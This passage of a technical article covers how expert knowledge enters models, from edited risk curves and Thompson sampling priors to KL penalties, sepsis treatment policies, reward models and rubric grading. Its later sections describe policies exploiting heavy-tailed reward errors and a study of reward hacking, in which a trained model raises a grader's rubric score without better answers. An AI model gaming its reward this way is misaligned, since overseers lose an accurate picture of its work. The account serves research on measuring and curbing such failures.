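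The team began with the drop in predicted risk above age 100, which gave these patients about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The physician saw no good evidence that such old people were safer, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of the 28. The program also showed that a disproportionate number of those affected were women, who tend to live longer. The team then smoothed out the jump in risk at 86 and finally set the effect of asthma to zero.

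The loss of 0.0004 measures how much worse the edited model fits the records, which doesn't show whether the physician's edit was a mistake. If centenarians survived because doctors treated them more aggressively, a model that correctly predicts the risk for untreated centenarians should fit those records less well. If they survived because they were unusually healthy, the edit made the model worse. Two extra errors among 28 patients are too few to show which explanation is right. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the program, reports the same drop above age 100 in two other kinds of model. The additive model alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, but all three models were trained on the same patients.

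In another session, a physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some edits corrected the model's picture of the disease. For example, the predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down, and the physician flattened the curve there. The physician also made a monotonic edit to the curve for breathing rate but rejected a straight line, which would have removed a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma and similar conditions who don't have sepsis.

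Other edits reflected the physician's view that a false alarm is safer than a missed case. For example, the physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though these are often measurement errors. This policy is reasonable, but building it into the risk curve makes the predicted probabilities harder to interpret. A hospital with different priorities could no longer tell how much of the score reflects medical knowledge and how much was added as a precaution. Lowering the alarm threshold would have much the same effect without changing the probabilities.

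Different people may edit the same model differently. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment, in which people with almost no debt got worse scores than people with a little. Five found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed it anyway, one to make the relationship simpler and the other because they thought people shouldn't get worse scores for having no debt. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth left the pattern as it was. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

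The program logs every edit with a time and a description. Users can add their reason for each edit and undo edits separately, and they must confirm all edits before saving the model. Wang and colleagues concede that users could still introduce a harmful bias despite these safeguards. But the log makes it possible to check users' reasons later, if those reasons include a mechanism that other records can confirm or refute.

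### Zeroing the effect or adding the missing variable

Setting the effect of asthma to zero gives asthmatics the average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, since asthmatics may well have a higher risk than other patients. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggests instead adding the missing information about treatment and retraining the model. The new feature could record whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. The retrained model would probably attribute the good outcomes to the care and a higher risk to the asthma.

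In the invented example from earlier, 950 of 1,000 asthmatics went to intensive care and 5% of them died, while 30% of the 50 who stayed at home died.

| Model | Predicted risk for an asthmatic at home |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 6% |
| Effect of asthma set to zero | about 11%, the average for all patients |
| Treatment added as a feature | 30% |

Zeroing the misleading effect removes the false reassurance, but the model still estimates only about a third of the true risk. Adding the treatment to the model recovers the full risk, and the expert only has to name the missing variable. The model doesn't use the expert's opinion about the size of the effect, which leaves less room for bias and lets the retrained model contradict the expert.

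However, this approach needs more from the data. The 30% estimate comes from 50 patients, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If doctors kept only the mildest cases at home, the true risk for a typical asthmatic is even higher. If they sent everyone with asthma to intensive care, the model would have to combine the effect of asthma among treated patients with the effect of treatment among people without asthma, and the hospital could not use its records to check whether that works. Often nobody recorded the treatment decision. The hospital can then only use zeroing or a number from the specialist until it has some unbiased cases.

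Removing the feature before training is less reliable than zeroing its learned effect afterwards. Weld points out that a learning algorithm uses the features it has as substitutes for those it lacks. Suppose the records also list inhaler prescriptions, which have no effect of their own but a correlation of 0.8 with asthma. In a simple linear model with both features on the same scale, removing asthma would give inhalers a coefficient of 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. Most of the false reassurance would remain in the inhaler coefficient, which no one had thought to check.

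### Penalties on named features

An analyst can also discourage a model from relying on a feature while it trains. The simplest way is to add a penalty that grows with the square of the feature's coefficient β. As Greenland notes, a squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior, so it can fail in the same way as the specialist's original prior. If the algorithm minimizes the total misfit plus a fixed penalty, more records eventually outweigh the penalty. If it minimizes the average misfit, as in the general formula that Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the penalty keeps its share. In a simplified version with one coefficient, the algorithm minimizes

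(β + 0.4)² + C × (β − 0.3)²

where 0.3 is the specialist's value and C sets the strength of the penalty. With C = 6.25, the result is 0.20 for any number of records, the same as with the bias term and unlimited data. This is because 6.25 is the specialist's precision of 25 divided by the maximum of 4 for the records. A penalty centred on zero can only shrink the false effect of −0.4 and never turns it positive. Rudin and colleagues mention cross-validation as a way to choose C, but with biased records this would favour a C near zero, for the same reason that it favours a g near 1.

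Images have no single coefficient to penalize. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side, one to recognize the object and the other to recognize a suspected confounder, such as the background. For each image, a standard technique produces a heat map of the regions that each network relies on. The training objective is

error on the object + λ₁ × error on the background + λ₂ × overlap of the heat maps

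The last term is a penalty that pushes the first network away from the regions that reveal the background. The most important measure is accuracy in the worst group, for instance water birds photographed on land. On a standard set of bird images, ordinary training reached 24% in the worst group and the best version of the new method reached 87%. Most of this gain doesn't come from the penalty, since an older method without it, which also shows the network all groups equally often, reached 86%. Three of the five versions of the new method did slightly worse than the older method. The penalty seems to matter more on a harder set of artificial dog pictures. There the new method reached 66% in the worst group, compared with 55% for the best competitor, although its results varied by about 9 points between runs.

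Here the expert names the confounder and labels it in the training images. An expert who names the wrong feature can make the network ignore something useful, such as a real sign of disease that happens to appear next to a hospital's label on an X-ray. Worst-group accuracy can reveal this mistake only if the sign and the hospital's label occur separately in some test images.

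## Expert knowledge in learned policies

A learned policy chooses the treatment itself, so the hospital sees outcomes only for the treatments the policy chooses. If an expert's prior makes a treatment look bad enough, the policy never tries it, and the hospital never collects the data that could correct the prior. With a prediction model, doctors still choose the treatments, and the hospital keeps collecting data on every treatment they use.

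### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, lets a policy start from an expert's prior and learn as it acts. To choose a treatment for each patient, the algorithm draws one possible success rate per treatment from its current probability distribution and picks the treatment with the highest draw. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution with the result. A treatment with a 10% chance of being the best therefore goes to about 10% of patients.

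Suppose a standard drug is known to help 50% of patients. A new drug helps 70%, but the expert's prior for it has a mean of 30%. The algorithm gives the new drug only when its draw exceeds 50%:

| Prior for the new drug | Weight in imaginary patients | Chance that the next patient gets it | Average wait for the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 10 | 9% | 11 patients |
| Beta(6, 14) | 20 | 3% | 31 patients |
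| Beta(12, 28) | 40 | 0.5% | 211 patients |

The expert is equally wrong in every row, but more certain further down. In an ordinary analysis, a prior with four times the weight takes four times as much data to shift by the same amount. Here the data also arrive more slowly, because a more certain prior makes the policy less likely to give the new drug. With Beta(3, 7), one success on the new drug would raise the chance that the next patient gets it from 9% to 17%, and one failure would lower it to 5%. A policy that always gave the drug with the higher average would never try the new one under any of these priors.

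An expert can also make the opposite mistake and overrate a useless drug. The algorithm then gives the drug often and soon collects enough data to correct the error, but the patients treated in the meantime get no benefit from it.

A robust mixture protects against excessive pessimism. If the analyst gives Beta(12, 28) 80% of the weight and a uniform prior the other 20%, the chance of trying the new drug rises from 0.5% to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%. The drawback is that more patients get the new drug if the expert was right.

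### The cost of a wrong prior

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on the damage. They compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with the same algorithm under the correct one, meaning the real distribution of success rates across many similar problems. The expected total rewards differ by at most

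2H² × TV × B

H is the number of decisions. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. H is squared because a wrong prior can change every choice, and each changed choice also affects what the algorithm learns for later choices.

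For ten patients, a distance of 0.01 between priors, and success rates that differ by at most 0.3, the guarantee limits the loss to 2 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6 recoveries. This is useful because giving all ten patients the worst drug would lose at most 10 × 0.3 = 3 recoveries. At a distance of 0.05, the limit is also 3, so the guarantee no longer improves on the worst case. Two normal priors are that far apart when their means differ by only an eighth of a standard deviation, and few experts are that accurate. With 100 patients, the guarantee stops being useful at a distance of 0.005.

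This is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some priors do this much damage, up to a constant factor, but many wrong priors will do less.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a simpler problem with two actions and two possible accounts of how well they work. Let p be the prior probability of the true account and T the number of decisions. The regret is the expected loss compared with always choosing the better action. In the worst case it grows in proportion to

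√(T/p) for a bad prior, and √((1 − p) × T) for a good one

Ignoring constants, the worst-case regret is about 10√T when an expert gives the truth a probability of 1% and about 0.1√T when the expert gives it 99%, a 100-fold difference. The worst case for a bad prior resembles the example of the two drugs above, in which one success rate is known and the expert wrongly believes that the alternative is slightly worse.

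The proof uses the fact that the average of 1/p over many runs stays at its starting value, however many patients follow. If p starts at 1%, that value is 100. Suppose that after a while the algorithm has found the truth in 90% of runs, so 1/p is close to 1 in them. In the remaining runs, 1/p must then average about 991, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.1%. The few patients who got the better drug in those runs happened to do badly, and the algorithm now gives the truth a lower probability than the expert did.

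Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general. They leave open whether a version that explores more could still benefit fully from a good prior.

### A reference policy as a prior

Experts can also shape a policy by example. A developer trains a reference policy to imitate them, then trains a new policy to earn more reward while penalizing departures from the reference. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference, training maximizes

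average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions a that the new policy takes. The developer chooses β, the price of departing from the reference. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring action. With it, the best policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

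Suppose experts choose an action with a probability of 0.001, and its reward is 3 points higher than that of every alternative:

| β | Factor exp(3/β) | Probability of the action in the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 22,026 | 96% |

The experts' near-veto holds at β = 1 and disappears at β = 0.3. Ordinary Bayesian updating weights evidence by its precision, but here the weight depends on β, which need not reflect the reward's accuracy. Lowering β from 1 to 0.3 has the same effect as counting the same score 3.3 times, as if each count were independent evidence.

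To keep the action at 2% with β = 0.3, the experts would have had to give it a probability of one in a million. People who can hardly tell 95% confidence from near certainty can't be expected to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

Only a probability of zero forbids an action. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, note that any policy that takes the action then incurs an infinite penalty. No reward can offset that penalty, even if the ban was a mistake. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The developer multiplies the probability of each answer by 0 if it contains a swear word and by 1 otherwise, then rescales. In practice, the simplest way is to discard forbidden answers and generate new ones.

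The formula also shows what happens to the experts' biases. For two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If doctors choose one of two equally good treatments twice as often out of habit, the penalized policy keeps that two-to-one ratio for every β, because the rewards are equal. The policy corrects a habit only where the habit lowers the measured reward.

### Rewards with rare, extreme errors

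The penalty should also limit the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty while being no better than the reference policy.

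For example, suppose the reference policy produces outputs that score above t with probability 1/t³, and the highest scores are all errors. A new policy behaves like the reference but produces such outputs slightly more often. In each row, its average reward rises by about 15:

| Score threshold t | Share of outputs above t, reference policy | Share of outputs above t, new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
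|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The more extreme the errors, the less often the new policy has to exploit them, so the smaller the KL divergence. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2 ≈ 113.

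This proves that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them, and Kwa and colleagues consider other outcomes more likely under a fixed β. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

The scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A search for inputs that one of the models overrated found only modest scores on extremely unlikely text. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13.

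Later measurements support the same conclusion. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the top fifth of one reward model's scores followed a normal curve in nine further examples from a mathematics competition. But the measurements are of scores rather than errors, and the top fifth of a sample contains little information about outputs as rare as one in a trillion.

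A reward with light tails can also be unsafe to maximize. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a test with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The chance that at least one answer was correct rose with the number of answers, but when a reward model picked the answer, accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

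One remedy is to replace the KL divergence in the penalty with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over the new policy's actions. Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, a few enormous ratios dominate the average, and the last column of the table rises where the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, though this class doesn't include tails as heavy as those in the table. In their experiments, higher-order versions kept the reward closer to true quality than the KL penalty did.

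A simpler remedy is to cap the reward, which Kwa and colleagues say prevents the problem. An expert may be able to supply the cap, since someone who can't score an answer exactly may still know that no answer deserves 10,000. With a cap of 5, the policy in the second row would gain at most about 0.005.

### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust both as the patient's condition changes. Researchers can't let an algorithm experiment on such patients, so they fit policies to past records. These policies are vulnerable to confounding by severity because doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, who die more often.

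Take 100 severe and 100 mild cases, with invented numbers. A vasopressor lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 severe and 10 mild cases. The expected death rates are then

with the drug: (80 × 40% + 10 × 8%) / 90 ≈ 36%

without the drug: (20 × 50% + 90 × 10%) / 110 ≈ 17%

The drug cuts the risk by a fifth in both groups but seems to double it when the groups are combined. A model that includes severity can correct this, but only to the extent that the records include what the doctors saw at the bedside. A hospital that followed an uncorrected policy would stop giving the drug, and would therefore stop collecting the data that could expose the mistake.

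Expert limits can restrain such a policy. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used records of 18,923 intensive care stays from the American database MIMIC-III. Their policy sets the doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours, and its reward rises as a standard score of organ failure falls. Following medical guidelines, they added lower limits of 92% for oxygen saturation and 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for urine output. Training limits the expected total of violations, so individual patients can still fall below either limit.

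A separate guard, which the algorithm learns from the records, keeps the policy close to combinations of patient condition and treatment that occur in the data. It contains expert knowledge indirectly because those treatments were doctors' choices. Yan and colleagues tested versions with and without each safeguard:

| Version | Agreement with clinicians' doses | Increased treatment when a limit was violated | Simulated deaths |
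|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | below 0.1% | 2% | not computable |
| Expert limits only | below 0.1% | 50% | not computable |
| Guard only | 57% | 37% | 2.3% |
| Both | 55% | 45% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.3% |

The expert limits made the policy respond to low oxygen and low urine output, but without the guard it still chose doses that almost no clinician had used. Most of the reduction in simulated deaths came with the guard. Adding the limits to the guard lowered simulated deaths by another 0.9 percentage points, about twice the standard deviation between training runs. With the guard alone, urine output was too low 19.0% less often than under the clinicians, and adding the limits increased that reduction only to 19.6%. The third column is also weak evidence of better care, since it uses the same thresholds as the expert limits used in training.

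No patient received treatment from this policy. A program estimated deaths by looking up similar past patients and using what happened to them next. The same program served as the policy's training environment. If patients on low doses had been less ill than their records show, simulated patients on low doses would recover too. The estimated 78% reduction in deaths is therefore subject to any confounding in the records. Errors also add up when a program simulates many steps, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Medical world models*.

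Researchers have since added expert limits to their tests of these policies. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a safety cost for sepsis based mainly on blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little blood. The stated reason is that the reward alone may not penalize dangerous conditions enough.

### A language model that proposes treatments

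A newer method for sepsis has no expert-written safety limits. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. For each decision, the language model generates eight proposals. A separate value model, trained on which patients survived, then picks the one it rates highest, favoring those on which its two internal estimates agree.

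This limits the value model more firmly than a penalty with a small β. Even if a combination always ranks first, the policy chooses it only when it appears among the eight proposals. If the imitating model gives it a probability of 0.001, the final probability is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

An error in the value model, however large, can multiply a combination's probability by at most eight. The penalized policy with β = 0.3 raised the same starting probability to 96% for a lead of 3 points.

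Pei and colleagues evaluated the policy on past records of 500 other patients from MIMIC-III. They scored death as −1 and survival as +1, discounted for time, and estimated the policy's value at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for clinicians. The difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Taken literally, a value of 0.88 implies that at most about 6% of patients would die, whereas 15% of these patients did. Such a large improvement from changing two doses should make readers suspicious, and Pei and colleagues say the values are not changes in mortality.

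The estimate gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the policy would have made. Such patients are rare, since a policy that matches doctors on half of all decisions matches them on ten in a row about once in a thousand cases. By the end of treatment, one patient had two-thirds of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500. A second estimate, which uses a fitted model instead of these weights, also favoured the policy, but it isn't independent of the main estimate, which uses the same model.

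At a hospital in Beijing with 571 patients, the difference in estimated value between the learned policy and the clinicians was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172). The researchers blended every policy with the clinicians' behaviour to control the weights. Random dosing, blended in the same way, had the same estimated value as the clinicians, so this test could hardly have detected a good policy.

Selection by the value model produced a similar result on the American data when a small numerical network replaced the language model as the imitator, so the estimated gain did not come from the language model. The expert knowledge in this method is the clinicians' recorded behaviour, including any habits they share.

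A hospital could add expert limits by removing forbidden doses from the proposals before the value model ranks them. The ban would hold however inaccurate the records made the value model. But the policy would never produce data on those doses, so the hospital would need evidence from another source to find out whether the ban was right.

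## Expert judgment in reward models

The value model for sepsis learned from a recorded outcome, whether each patient survived or died. A reward model for written answers usually learns from the choices that people, called annotators, make between answers, so it picks up their habits along with their knowledge.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model goes from scores to choices. Training works in the opposite direction and looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. When an annotator has picked answer a over answer b, the quantity to minimize is

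loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when a leads by two points. Each training step widens the chosen answer's lead, and widens it more if the current scores made that choice look unlikely. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the lead settles where the predicted probability of a matches the share of annotators who pick it. If 73 of 100 pick a, the lead is ln(73/27), or about one point.

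A neural network computes the scores from the text, so it learns which features of an answer predict the annotators' choices. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but annotators pick the longer one 65% of the time. The fitted model then scores the longer answer ln(65/35) = 0.62 points higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same annotators would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce the gap.

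Training a policy on the scores amplifies the annotators' preference for the long version. If the reference policy writes the long and short versions equally often, and the penalty for departing from it has weight β = 0.3, the trained policy writes the long version 89% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so more than 99% of the time, although annotators chose the long version only 65% of the time.

The scores also hide disagreement among annotators. If half of them always prefer a blunt answer and the other half always prefer a gentle one, the two answers' scores are equal, just as they would be if every annotator chose at random.

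### An expert-written reward with a learned correction

An expert who doesn't want to leave the reward to annotators can write part of it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, split the reward for a robot into two parts:

reward = expert-written reward + learned correction

They derive this from Bayes' rule. The expert-written reward is the mean of a normal prior for the true reward, and the comparisons are the data. The most probable reward minimizes

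loss on the comparisons + correction² / (2 × variance of the prior)

Suppose a physician writes a reward function that scores an answer with an urgent referral one point higher than a reassuring answer, and the prior for this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Annotators without medical training pick the reassuring answer in 70% of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Lead of the referral | Predicted share preferring the referral |
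|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 58% |
| 100 | −0.56 | 36% |
| 1,000 | −0.81 | 31% |

The physician may be right about the referral, but with enough comparisons, the annotators' preference for reassurance still outweighs the physician's judgment. The same failure occurred with the asthma records.

In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with a hard bound that keeps the correction between −1 and 1, so one outcome's lead over another can shift by at most two points, however many comparisons follow. That bound is too loose to preserve the referral's lead, which falls by only 1.85 points even with unlimited data. With a bound of 0.25, the referral would keep a lead of at least half a point, but the bound would also limit how far the data could correct the physician's mistakes.

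In most of the robot experiments, a program that knew the true reward compared short clips of the robot's behaviour. The written rewards were simple, such as points for having the robot's hand close to an object. On two tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the learned correction raised this to 100%. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real robot arm. After 800,000 steps, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts at a task that involved picking up a block, while PEBBLE, a standard method that learns from comparisons alone, never succeeded. On a pushing task the gap was smaller, with 95% success compared to 90% for PEBBLE.

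Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for another task, and the written reward again sped up learning. However, the volunteers saw a cumulative reward for each clip as a hint, so this did not test unaided human judgment.

The robot also reached 100% when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the written reward, so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The correction receives the written reward as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. The written rewards were also small enough for the correction to outweigh them. A correction with the same bound could not fix an expert-written reward that differed by five points between two outcomes.

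Such a repair needs accurate comparisons. When 10% of the comparisons in the button task were wrong, a method without a hand-written reward succeeded 16% of the time, and adding one raised this to 99%. When 15% were wrong, the success rate was 2% without the hand-written reward and 46% with it. The hand-written reward in these tests was sensible. If the expert and the annotators are both wrong, the hand-written reward and the comparisons can't correct each other.

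Cao and colleagues also let GPT-5 write the first part of the reward. For a walking robot, GPT-5's version added up points for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stood still got half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, so standing still gets only a sixth of the maximum.

An expert's belief could also serve as a prior on the preference itself. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts a beta prior on the probability that people prefer one answer to another. If a physician's prior for the referral were Beta(7, 3), one choice against the referral would lower the expected probability that people prefer it from 70% to 64% (7/11). The paper itself uses a uniform prior because informative annotations are hard to collect for each pair.

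### A trust value for each annotator

If annotators differ in quality, training can try to learn whom to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present a method called TriTrust that gives annotator k a trust value αₖ and estimates it together with the scores:

probability that annotator k prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ × (r(a) − r(b))))

With αₖ = 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For pairs in which one answer leads by a point, the best-fitting trust value depends on how often the annotator picks the leader:

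| Picks the higher-scoring answer | Best-fitting trust value |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 27% | −1.0 |
| 10% | −2.2 |

Each comparison moves the trust value by an amount proportional to

(1 if the annotator picked a, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability of a) × (r(a) − r(b))

When the trust value starts at zero, the predicted probability is 50%. On average, an annotator who picks the leader 73% of the time then raises the value by 0.23, one who picks at random leaves it unchanged, and one who picks the leader 27% of the time lowers it by 0.23.

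The trust value multiplies the annotator's influence on the scores, so a value of zero removes that influence and a negative value reverses each choice. Reversing choices can be useful because an annotator who has mixed up the two buttons and picks the better answer 10% of the time provides as much information as one who picks it 90% of the time.

The formula contains only the product of trust and score difference, so reversing the sign of every trust value and every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose answer a leads b by one point, three annotators have a trust value of 1 and a fourth has −1. The model predicts that the first three pick a 73% of the time and the fourth 27%. It makes the same predictions if b leads by one point and the trust values are −1, −1, −1 and 1. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap between the annotators' comparisons and the largest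 absolute trust value fixed at 1, the data determine the scores up to an added constant and this overall sign, but a policy trained on scores with the wrong sign would pursue the worst behaviour.

The solution is to start with equal trust in every annotator and all scores at zero. The first update is then an ordinary fit in which each annotator has one vote, so the majority sets the direction. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the true preferences, the method found the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed the preferences, it found the wrong sign in all 200. When the scores started at large random values, the majority no longer reliably set the direction, and even with three reliable annotators, only 36% of runs ended with the right sign.

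The gain can be large when most annotators are reliable. In a simulated task where a robot sweeps a puck into a hole, with one contrarian among four annotators, TriTrust reached about 85% success while PEBBLE stayed near zero. Training on the true reward reached 100%. All the annotators in these experiments were computer programs.

Shared habits are probably more common than contrarians among real annotators, and such habits can make the method backfire. Suppose four annotators pick whichever answer is longer, while a physician picks the accurate one. The majority sets the scores, so longer answers score higher. If the accurate answer is usually the shorter one, the physician's trust value turns negative and the model counts the physician's choices in reverse. With equal weights, the physician would still have had a fifth of the votes. A single trust value also can't describe someone who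 is reliable about diagnoses but has odd preferences about tone.

### Seed questions and value judgments

For factual questions, seed questions would determine the sign without assuming that most annotators are reliable. For example, the analyst could mix in comparisons between an answer that gives the right drug dose and one that gives a dangerous dose. Requiring the correct answer to score higher rules out the reversed solution, and each annotator's record on these pairs indicates how far to trust that person, as in the Classical Model.

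Value judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer, such as how bluntly a doctor should describe a poor prognosis, or how many unnecessary emergency room visits are worth one early diagnosis. An analyst who marks one of two such answers as correct is acting as another annotator and treating their own opinion as the truth. Many comparisons involve both facts and values. Seed questions can test whether an annotator knows the right doses, but an annotator who does may still have unusual views on how blunt a doctor should be.

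One substitute is to show annotators the same pair twice and check whether they make the same choice. If an annotator picks the better answer with probability p, independently each time, the two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If an expert picks the better answer with probability p, two independent judgments of the same pair agree 82% of the time for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. We can therefore estimate the size of a trust value from consistency, but not its sign. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and people who remember their first choice will seem more consistent than they are.

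Agreement between experts does not establish that they are accurate. Two annotators who each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, and so do two who each pick it 10% of the time. High agreement may come from shared knowledge, shared values or a shared habit. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that a single score will misrepresent at least one expert's judgment.

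Cases on which almost everyone agrees can show whether a learned reward has the right sign. For example, a reversed reward would prefer an answer that tells a man with crushing chest pain to take a nap over one that tells him to call an ambulance. But easy pairs don't show how an annotator judges hard ones, and an annotator who favours long answers still picks the right one whenever it is also the longer one. The analyst can partly fix this by making the better answer shorter in half the pairs. Someone still has to decide which cases count as agreed, so these cases don't remove a bias that everyone shares.

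It would be sensible to learn the direction of the reward from cases where experts agree, and to estimate the noise in their answers from repeated pairs. Any remaining disagreement between consistent experts is a difference in values, and a weight computed from their answers cannot determine whose values should prevail.

### Rubrics written by professionals

In a rubric, experts state their values in advance as written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares general principles such as honesty to a prior over criteria, and the rubric for a particular question to that prior updated after seeing the question. The survey acknowledges that the comparison is loose. Many methods use one fixed rubric per question and don't represent uncertainty about it.

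HealthBench, a test of medical advice from language models, contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. PRBench does something similar with experts in law and finance. A language model acts as the grader and decides for each criterion whether an answer meets it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compute the reward as

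score = (points for desirable criteria met + points for undesirable criteria avoided) / total points

where the total ignores minus signs. Anyone can read the criteria and the points, so an author's bias is easier to find than in a network trained on comparisons. The formula doesn't remove that bias, and training spreads it to every answer.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench includes 34 general criteria that reflect physician consensus, along with about 61,000 physician judgments of whether particular answers meet them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts the average physician's agreement with other physicians at 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5 at best. Agreement was 0.74 for criteria about handling health data and 0.57 for those about complex responses. Mahmoud and colleagues found agreement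 of about 0.8 between strong graders and human experts on a different set of medical and science questions. They place this within the range of human agreement reported for HealthBench and PRBench, so a grader can be about as good as another professional and still be wrong fairly often.

### Training against a rubric

A policy trained on a rubric can raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to measure how much of this comes from the grader. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

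Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These are shares of newly credited criteria, not of the final score. With the weak grader, the policy's HealthBench score also peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, it kept most or all of its gain.

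The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

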